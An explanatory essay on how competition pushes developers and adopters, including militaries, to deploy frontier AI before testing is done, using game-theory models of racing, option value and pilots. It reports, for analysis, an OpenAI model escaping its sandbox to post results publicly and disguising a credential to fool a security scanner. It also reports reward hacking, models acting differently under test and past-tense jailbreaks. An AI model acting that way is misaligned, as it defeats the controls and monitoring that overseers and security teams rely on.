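# Competitive pressure to adopt frontier AI systems before their behavior is understood

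## What does it mean to be forced to adopt a system nobody understands yet?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, to arrange for the newest AI models to reach its forces within 30 days of their public release. The reason given in his memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how far a model does what people intend.

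Forced adoption means adopting a system sooner than one would otherwise choose to, because rivals have it or soon will. Navies, trading firms and armies have faced versions of this choice for more than a century. A new system threatens to make their existing ones worthless, and rivals are pursuing it. They adopt it before anyone has tested it properly, because waiting looks more dangerous than a fault. An organisation that would have adopted the system just as early without rivals is not being forced. Outsiders often cannot tell the two cases apart, since a leader who wants a new system has every reason to mention the competition.

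Two kinds of organisation make the decisions. A developer builds a system and decides when to release it, and an adopter uses the system in its own work. OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT, and a hospital or army that gives ChatGPT to its staff is an adopter. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines "general-purpose" as able to perform a wide variety of tasks.

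Pre-deployment evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it behaves before releasing or using it. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Developers and adopters can both do it. Developers mostly want to know whether the model could do serious harm in anyone's hands, while adopters mostly want to know whether it works on their own cases.

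A system becomes obsolete when it loses value because a better one has appeared, even if the system itself hasn't changed. After Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, older battleships steamed and fired as well as before but were worth much less.

### Three conditions

Organisations hurry for many reasons, and most of them involve no rival. Forced adoption needs three things at once.

An organization is forced to adopt a system only if its rivals can get it too. A navy with a secret design can take its time until the secret leaks. With a publicly released AI model, an organization doesn't have that time, because its competitors can subscribe on the first day unless the developer or a government limits who may buy.

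An organisation is forced to adopt a system only if it would also lose something by having it later than its rival. This loss, the lag cost, can range from a few customers to a war. People assume it more often than they demonstrate it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists ways an AI developer can benefit from coming first: it can patent an invention or keep it secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. It also lists advantages of coming second. The follower uses the leader's research for free and knows more about what buyers want and what regulators will allow. Some business scholars think the follower usually does better, and Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist. Organisations that adopt AI can also benefit from waiting, since they can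 watch what goes wrong elsewhere.

Finally, testing must take longer than the organisation can safely trail its rivals. Suppose a proper evaluation takes T months, and the organisation can trail by L months before the delay does serious harm. If T is smaller than L, it can finish testing in time, however fierce the competition. Only when T exceeds L must it either fall seriously behind or adopt a system it doesn't yet understand. A little evidence on T comes from the Pentagon. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT joined the military's tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. Even at the mild end of military use, T ran well past 30 days.

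The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is a case that fails these conditions. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts how schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the vortex ring state, an aerodynamic phenomenon that can make a rotor lose lift. In April 2000 that phenomenon caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention competition from a rival's tiltrotor. The source of the pressure affects the remedy, because whoever sets a funding deadline can move it, but nobody can move a rival's launch date alone.

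### Pressure to release and pressure to use

Competition puts pressure on developers to release AI systems and on adopters to use them. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They also observe that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy AI quickly, and that these can limit the chance to study its effects and put safeguards in place.

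Premature release and premature adoption can happen separately. A developer may rush out a model that hardly anyone needs soon. An adopter may take a model that its developer tested for a year and, within a week, give it a job that nobody tested it for. A rule about release would not prevent that. The effects also differ, since a developer that releases too early passes the same untested behaviour to every customer at once, while an adopter that moves too early exposes its own operations and the people who depend on them.

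More often the two pressures reinforce each other, as they do in the US military. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff, and to test what they adopt. Because that gap depends on when developers release new models, the agencies can fall behind even if every foreign army stands still. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, was blunter in January. He promised that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", the trade site ExecutiveGov reported. So when AI companies race one another, adopters have to catch up again after each release.

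Buyers then pass the pressure back to developers. Hegseth made delivery within 30 days a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that is slow to hand over its latest model may lose the sale. Ordinary customers add similar pressure whenever they switch to the newest model.

Buyers mostly do not reward the developer that tests longest, and Askell and colleagues explain why. Passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and buyers of a complex machine-learning model are in much the same position. If they cannot see how risky a model is, they cannot pay more for a safer one. They can see release dates and benchmark scores, so developers have more to gain by competing on those. There is some evidence for each link in this circle, but how strongly the whole circle speeds things up is debated, and probably differs a lot between an army and a chain of dental clinics.

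### What "not understood" means

The gaps in people's knowledge differ from system to system. A navy knows what a new warship is for and can measure its speed, armour and rate of fire in trials, but it cannot test the ship in battle until it has an enemy to fight.

The owner of a trading program can read every line of its code and replay it against last year's prices. But a replay can't show how the program's orders will move live prices, which depends partly on how other firms' programs react. The owner can learn this only by trading in a live market, and sometimes the result is a flash crash, a sudden and violent swing in prices.

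A general-purpose model is harder to understand than either of these. Inspecting it does not help much because it consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. It also has no single purpose to test it against. A small change in wording can defeat a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe how putting harmful requests in the past tense got models to answer when they would normally refuse. In another experiment they describe, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores barely moved, so an adopter who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

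*Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a paper on unintended habits that models pick up in the later stages of training, reports that developers typically discover the full range of a model's failures only after deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary tests miss so much. The tests cover too few uses. They rely on hard or hostile prompts, which are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in everyday traffic. And models sometimes behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

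Their own method is a partial answer. They take the opening of real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the faults. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

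Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. They also find that their method would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. But the main forecasts come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and leave out the business version and the API, which a bank or a ministry would probably use. A developer can therefore get better at predicting how the model will behave for the public and still know little about how it will behave for these institutions.

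Frontier models also keep changing while people study them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) discusses the Pentagon and contrasts the AI that armed forces have fielded for years, which did one task and stayed fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. Testers could examine the older kind once and leave it in service. When a developer updates a model every few months, what an adopter learned about one version may not hold for the next. In the inequality above, T starts again with each update, and every version may be replaced before anyone finishes testing it.

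### How the idea entered writing on AI

By 2026, this worry was well established in catalogues of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on repeated surveys of 272 experts, has a category called "competitive dynamics" for the risk that developers or states race each other and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Three earlier works had each explained the reasoning from a different perspective.

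In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, former US secretary of the navy Richard Danzig accepts that the United States will pursue military technological superiority but denies that superiority is the same as security. He argues that superiority deters attacks but not accidents, which complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies will produce. New technology also spreads quickly, often to states with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety, and a pathogen or AI system that one of them releases by mistake can harm everyone else. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, and acknowledges that nobody can reliably estimate the size of the risk. He doesn't expect much from keeping "humans in the loop", and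 recommends that the armed forces plan for accidents, design systems that limit the damage when they fail, and work with opponents on shared controls.

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked this question about companies. Suppose several firms are building similar systems, each wants to finish first, and money spent on safety could have been spent on speed. If one firm cuts its safety work, it improves its chance of finishing ahead of the others, so they cut theirs too. The firms end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut, but with riskier products, and all of them would have preferred that nobody cut. Economists call this a collective action problem.

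Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they do not race to the bottom on safety in this way. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures and so raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. In 2019 they saw few comparable incentives for AI companies. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Firms may also keep trying to stay ahead of each other with no end point, and the closer the competition, the more tempting it is to trade safety for speed.

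Scharre, a defence analyst, objected to calling competition over AI an "arms race". In the academic literature, an arms race involves abnormal growth in military spending. The political scientist Michael Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth during an arms race above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

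Scharre does not find this reassuring, because a state that merely believes it is in a race may cut its testing to field a system first. That part of his argument holds up whatever has happened to budgets since 2020, because none of the three conditions for forced adoption involves money. An army could meet all of them while spending a fraction of one percent of its budget on AI. His evidence that belief has this effect is weaker, since it consists mostly of analogies such as the Osprey and the rush to market with self-driving cars. Hegseth's memorandum is better evidence. It uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments to avoid, and lists test and evaluation among the areas in which officials must clear away "blockers".

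Even an organisation as slow as a defence ministry can adopt a system too fast, before it has learned what it is buying. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment and still went into production before its first test flight.

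## When does it pay to adopt before testing is finished?

Adopting a system before anyone has finished testing it can be a sensible decision. It depends on how likely a fault is, what the fault would cost, how much of the risk a test would remove, and what the organisation loses while it waits. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly for factories and patents. The simplest case is an adopter that bears its own losses. (Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the harder case in which one competitor's failure ruins them all.)

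Suppose an insurer is considering letting a new AI model settle its claims. The model has a 20% chance of being faulty (p = 0.2), and using a faulty model would cost the insurer L = $100 million in wrong payments and lawsuits. A sound model earns g = $10 million every half-year for two years, after which it is obsolete. The insurer can test the model first. The test takes half a year but is otherwise free, and it is always accurate.

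If the insurer adopts now, it has an 80% chance of earning 40 and a 20% chance of losing 100, so its expected value is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12. If it tests first, it gives up half a year of earnings but never uses a faulty model, so its expected value is 0.8 × 30 = 24. Testing removes an expected loss of pL = 20 and costs (1−p)g = 8 in missed earnings.

Even with no rival, the insurer should skip the test if the chance of a fault is below one in eleven, about 9%, because the expected loss is then smaller than the missed earnings. The same is true if the insurer can switch off a faulty model quickly enough to keep the loss below 40.

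### The option value of waiting

The difference between 24 and 12 is the option value of waiting, which is what an organisation gains by delaying a costly choice until it knows more. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains it with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 after costs, and the usual business-school rule is to build whenever that figure is positive. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so a firm that builds immediately gives up $86.

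Waiting has this value only if the firm cannot get its money back and can still invest later. A firm that must choose between today and never should build today. Even a firm that can wait should sometimes build now. In Pindyck's example, it should if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting a year then outweighs the protection against a fall in price.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a general theory of investment. They describe the value of waiting for "better (but never complete) information". Even an imperfect test can therefore justify a delay, provided the firm would learn enough, soon enough, that it might change its mind. In the model in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm that takes longer to install a new technology may also pay less to buy it and adjust to it, but it must weigh that saving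 against the profits a quicker rival will take.

### How a rival removes it

Suppose now that the insurer loses customers if it has the model half a year later than its competitor. Call this lag cost d. Testing is then worth 24 − d, and it pays only if

pL > (1−p)g + d.

With these numbers, the insurer should test as long as d is below 12. So the most it should be willing to lose to a rival by testing equals the option value of waiting.

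The lag cost depends on what the other insurer does. Suppose the two are identical and whichever adopts first takes customers worth $15 million from the other. If neither is first, no customers switch. The table shows one insurer's expected payoff in millions of dollars.

| | Rival adopts now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer adopts now** | 12 | 27 |
| **Insurer tests first** | 9 | 24 |

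An insurer does better by 3 if it adopts now, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both adopt an untested model and get 12 each, though each would have got 24 if both had tested. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described for AI developers, and game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma. Neither insurer has miscalculated, and both may already understand that the test is worth having, so explaining the option value of waiting to them would not change their decisions.

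A lone insurer would skip the test only if the chance of a fault were below 9%. With this rival, it would skip the test at any chance up to about 23%. Competition has more than doubled the risk of a fault that the insurer will accept without checking, even though the model is no safer.

Real firms can also choose when to adopt, which makes things worse. Suppose one firm plans to adopt in June, expecting to profit from being first. Its rival would do better to adopt in May, so the first firm should move in April, and so on. The dates keep getting earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) proved in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that this threat of pre-emption (moving early to secure an advantage that would otherwise go to a rival) equalises the profits of two competing firms. The result doesn't extend to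 markets with more firms, which is a reason to be careful when applying it to frontier AI.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) combines pre-emption with the option value of waiting. Two firms can each pay a fixed sum to start research on the same patent, whose value rises and falls at random. Once a firm starts, it makes the discovery at a random moment, and the first firm to do so gets the patent's full value. A firm without a rival should wait until the project's expected value reaches β/(β−1) times its cost, where β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate and on the expected growth and volatility of the patent's value. With interest at 4%, no expected growth and volatility of 20% a year, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

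When a second firm competes and discovery follows so quickly that whoever starts first almost always wins, the leader invests as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs. Waiting no longer has option value, so the firm returns to the simple rule that Pindyck criticised.

Weeds also found that competition can make firms wait longer than a firm without rivals would. Each firm may delay research for fear that starting would prompt its rival to start sooner too, setting off a race. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. This outcome is more likely when the value of the prize is volatile and when an early start gives only a small chance of winning before the other firm responds. Fudenberg and Tirole reached a similar conclusion. If the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can adopt late, and neither has a reason to adopt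 earlier.

In another version of the insurance example, being late still loses an insurer 15, but being early gains it only 5, because most of the customers who leave its rival go without insurance. If the rival tests, adopting now brings 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than the 24 from testing. If the rival adopts now, testing brings 9, which is less than the 12 from adopting. So each insurer does best by doing what the other does. They could both test or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Weeds describes rushing as somewhat irrational, since each firm moves early only because it fears that its rival will.

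### When the rival's progress is hidden

Often an organisation doesn't know how far its rivals have got. In that last version of the example, the insurer should test if it thinks there is less than a 70% chance that its rival will adopt now, and rush if it thinks the chance is higher. A rumour could be enough to make it rush, even if the rival was testing all along.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a related problem in science, in which two researchers work on the same question. Each makes a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. Waiting longer improves the paper but raises the risk that the other researcher publishes first and gets the credit. An AI developer with a finished but half-tested model is in much the same position, except that the public may have to live with any problems the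 developer left unfixed.

In a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, when two researchers differ in ability, the one who makes discoveries faster also lets them mature longer before publishing. A likely reason is that the faster researcher has less to fear from a slower rival, who probably doesn't have a breakthrough yet. If that carries over to AI, the developer most likely to cut its testing short is one that believes it has fallen behind, or can't tell whether it has. The model doesn't imply that speeding everyone up would improve the work, because each researcher would then have more reason to worry about the others.

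A rival's hesitation can also be evidence of a fault. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, models two players who privately receive evidence about the same risky project. If one is about to invest first, the other has held back, perhaps because it has seen something bad. Players who allow for this wait for more evidence before investing, although competition still drives the expected profit from investing down to zero. In the insurers' original game, testing becomes the better choice when the chance of a fault reaches 23%. If a competitor's hesitation raised the insurer's estimate from 20% to 25%, the insurer should therefore test after all. It would have to notice the hesitation first, and a company that keeps its test results secret usually doesn't reveal why it is waiting.

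### Which tests go first

Real tests miss some faults, so suppose the half-year test catches only a fraction q of them. Testing is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × (1−q) × 100, or 4 + 20q. Adopting now is worth 12, so even without a rival the test has to catch at least 40% of faults to justify the delay. With a lag cost of d, the required fraction rises to 0.4 + d/20.

As competition increases, the insurer gives up its weakest tests first. A test that catches 60% of faults stops being worth running when the lag cost reaches 4, while one that catches 90% is worth running until the lag cost reaches 10. This is a problem for frontier models because Williams and colleagues found that ordinary tests miss a lot. A manager who wants to launch early can fairly say that the evaluation probably wouldn't have found the problem anyway. Better tests find more faults and are also harder to justify skipping.

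Whether a test is worth running depends on how long it takes as well as how many faults it catches. If the lag cost builds up evenly to 15 over half a year, the perfect half-year test removes an expected loss of 20 but costs 8 in earnings and 15 in customers, so the insurer skips it. A rough test that takes a month and catches only 20% of faults removes an expected loss of 4 and costs about 3.8, so it is just worth running. An organisation under pressure may therefore drop the only test that would have found most of the faults and still truthfully report that it tests every model.

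### The case for learning through use

All of this assumes the insurer can find the fault without using the model on real claims. Some faults appear only when real people use a system in ways its makers didn't expect. OpenAI reported in 2022, after two years of selling access to its language models, that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. If an organisation learns nothing by waiting, waiting has no option value and is a pure loss.

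Delaying adoption can also hurt the people the model would serve. Besides the missed earnings of 8, customers would wait longer for their money. If the model read scans in a hospital, a delay would mean that doctors found some patients' tumours later than the model would have.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) turns this argument into a model. A regulator chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per period but may do damage D, which is larger than b. The regulator thinks the chance of damage is μ. Wider adoption in the first period makes any damage more likely to come to light.

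Suppose the regulator can reverse the adoption. Let b be the benefit per period, μ the chance of damage, and D the size of the damage. Full adoption now is worth b − μD in the first period. The regulator stops if harm has appeared, so the second period is worth δ(1−μ)b, where δ is the weight on the future. The total is positive when μ is below (1+δ)b/(D+δb). (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, where the algebra gives a plus.) With b = 1, D = 4 and δ = 0.9, the regulator should adopt if the chance of damage is below 39%, compared with 25% if use could teach the regulator nothing. Between 25% and 39%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the system causes harm.

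If nobody can reverse the adoption, then with the same numbers the regulator should adopt fully only when the chance of damage is below about 15%. At 25% it should adopt at half scale, and somewhat above that it should not adopt at all.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) recommended gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and Gans traces much of the disagreement to how people learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this knowledge arrives with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for harms such as misinformation or disruption to schools, which are hard to assess without real deployment, according to *Economic Policy*'s summary of the paper. Both assumptions are probably right for some risks, since laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice but not much about how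 it will affect homework.

The insurer could also take a middle course between laboratory testing and full adoption by running the model on a tenth of its claims for half a year. Suppose any fault would show up during this pilot and cost a tenth as much as under full adoption, and the insurer would then stop. The pilot is worth 0.8 × (1 + 30) − 0.2 × 10 = 22.8, almost as much as the perfect test and far more than adopting outright. This is the strongest argument for early use, but it only supports use on a small scale.

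### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI makes a version of this argument for its own releases and calls the approach "iterative deployment". In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with more caution than their abilities called for, so OpenAI at first withheld its model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which each release provides lessons for the next and society has time to adapt.

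OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example. The company gave some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, and watched what it did. During one benchmark run, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to a public website, in line with the benchmark's rules. In another task, it split up and disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious repeat.

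Limited use exposed a real fault there, with little harm. But the same episode is evidence against the idea that developers can learn from each model what to expect from the next. Earlier models had given up when they met the sandbox's restrictions, so experience with them would have suggested that the sandbox was good enough. OpenAI concedes in the 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

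Gradual release also depends on being able to undo any damage. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The posting hurt nobody, since it only described a better way to train a small language model, but a leaked password or a recipe for a pathogen would have been just as impossible to recall. For the insurer, a pilot is better than full adoption as long as a failure during the pilot loses less than 64. If a single bad decision can lose the full 100 even at a tenth of the scale, the pilot is worth only 4.8, and the insurer would do better to run the laboratory test.

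The damage from a failure also depends on who else uses the system. An insurer whose model breaks down can normally hire outside firms to process claims for a few weeks. It can't do this if those firms use the same model and every other insurer is calling them too. When a developer releases a model to all its customers on the same day, the release can't serve as a pilot, however cautious each customer is, because none of them can learn from another's failure in time.

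Some faults also stay hidden during use. The insurer's pilot has to reveal at least 40% of faults to be better than adopting outright, the same proportion as the laboratory test. It will easily meet that threshold for crashes, but it may not for slight underpayments to claimants with foreign names, since no single claim looks wrong. Six months without a visible problem would then make the insurer more confident when it shouldn't be.

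David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026. In *The Atlantic*, he criticised the company's heavy reliance on iterative deployment. He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power stations, according to *OpenAI又走一位安全关键人物* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 中新经纬. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It adds that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

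Competition weakens the case for a pilot, just as it weakens the case for testing. An insurer that uses the new model on a tenth of its claims is still behind its competitors on the rest. If the pilot reduces the cost of lagging by only a tenth, from 15 to 13.5, it is worth 9.3, while adopting outright is worth 12.

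## What changes when a failure would harm every competitor?

When an insurer's model fails, its rival loses nothing and may even gain customers, but some failures would hurt every competitor. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), Teller privately urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that such a disaster was improbable, but Teller and others worried until after the first test. Emery and colleagues think the government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

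A shared risk is one that harms every competitor, whichever of them causes it. It changes the insurer's calculation in two ways. Testing its own system no longer fully protects a company, because a rival's untested system can harm it just as much. But each company also has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, which an insurer doesn't have. Economists who model AI races disagree about which effect is stronger.

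### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early, simple model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster that destroys everything the teams value. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

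Suppose two teams are at maximum enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Both capabilities are public, and one team leads by 0.3. The team behind considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it will cut its safety to zero if that lets it win. The highest safety level at which the leader can still win is therefore 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be perfectly safe and still win. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42%.

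If each team knows only its own capability, the average falls to 33%. If neither team knows even its own capability, the average falls to zero. In that case, a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins and would make winning worth less, so both teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the race becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

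They also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the example, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%, because the best two of three teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains that when capabilities vary more widely, a firm probably has to give up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams would be 67%.

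In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the tiniest lead decides the race. Emery and colleagues object that real research involves luck, so they add a measure of "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. They find that revealing capabilities then has two opposite effects. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are nearly level and start cutting corners. The second effect is larger in a very decisive race, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, a competitor gains less by cutting corners, and revealing capabilities usually makes the race safer.

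Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, the risk goes up. Competitors who are behind take fewer safety precautions, and everyone is tempted to rely on others' safety work.

The teams in these models choose their safety level once. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the race unfolds over time. A competitor that waits can learn to make the technology safe, but a laggard may use it before learning how. As Emery and colleagues summarise this work, a larger gap between the competitors makes disaster more likely when enmity is high and less likely when it is low. A likely reason is that a laggard determined not to lose can win only by using the technology before it is safe, while one who minds losing less will let the leader finish. A big lead always improves safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model,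 but Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that this holds only if the laggard is willing to lose.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, above a critical market size, firms keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed.

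Suppose one company is already building AGI, with a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost every company $100 billion. A second company that stays out has an expected loss of $30 billion. If it joins, the race speeds up and the chance of disaster rises to 40%, but the second company gets a 50% chance of winning $50 billion if there is no disaster. Its expected value in billions is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. It joins because it expects to lose $5 billion less than by staying out. Both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would cost them nothing.

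Dziuda said in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that because a catastrophe would also hit firms outside the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The researchers think this helps explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while still building as fast as they can. A chief executive who sincerely feared the technology could make the same choice as one who didn't.

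Tan goes further and argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference to when companies launch. Two competitors are each able to launch AGI at a cost of $10 billion. It has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case whoever launched first gets its full value V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each loses $200 billion. The payoffs, in billions, are

launching first: 0.8V − 0.2 × 200 − 10

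letting the rival launch first: −0.2 × 200.

The expected loss of 40 appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and launching first is better whenever V is above 12.5. That threshold would be the same if the disaster cost $2 trillion. With an expected loss of 40, launching has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, each company would rather launch at an expected loss than let its rival launch first. Someone who counted both companies' losses would wait until V reached 112.5.

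A company that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 60 by letting the rival launch first and at most 50 by launching first. It would therefore launch first even if its AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the company most afraid of AGI may be in the greatest hurry to build it.

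The weak point in this argument is its assumption that if the company waits, the rival will launch at once, with the same chance of disaster. Only then do the two losses cancel. If the rival would wait too, the company loses nothing by holding back and shouldn't launch until V reaches 62.5. If the rival would launch a year later, after more safety research, the losses cancel only in part. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different conclusion in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that they describe a choice made before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate.

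### When would competitors stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in their July 2026 paper and ask what two firms would do if each could see whether the other had stopped.

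In the main model, both firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

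A firm that continues for a moment longer raises its future profits by some proportion and risks losing all of them. When both firms are at technology level t, stopping makes sense once

∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t),

where π is the firm's profit and λ is the hazard rate. If another year of progress would raise profits by 10% and the hazard rate is 12% a year, the firm should stop, provided its rival stops too.

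The first level at which this condition holds is an upper bound on how far the technology advances. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and also stops, because it has no reason to continue alone. Both firms know this, so neither goes past that level. The argument also holds for more than two firms. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. A firm with a more advanced rival has at least as much reason to continue, so the leader always gets at least that far.

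As an example, suppose two firms divide a prize of fixed size, and firm 1's share is

e^(kx₁) / (e^(kx₁) + e^(kx₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are the firms' technology levels and k measures how sensitive the shares are to a lead. (This is called a logit contest.) Let k = 0.2 and let the hazard rate be 0.01t, so that it rises by one percentage point a year. For two level firms, a little more progress raises profits at a rate of k/2, or 10% a year. The hazard rate reaches 10% in year 10, which is the upper bound. Against a rival stuck at zero, the gain is k/(e^(kt) + 1), which shrinks as the lead grows and equals the hazard rate at about 5.2. So the more advanced firm stops somewhere between 5.2 and 10 years.

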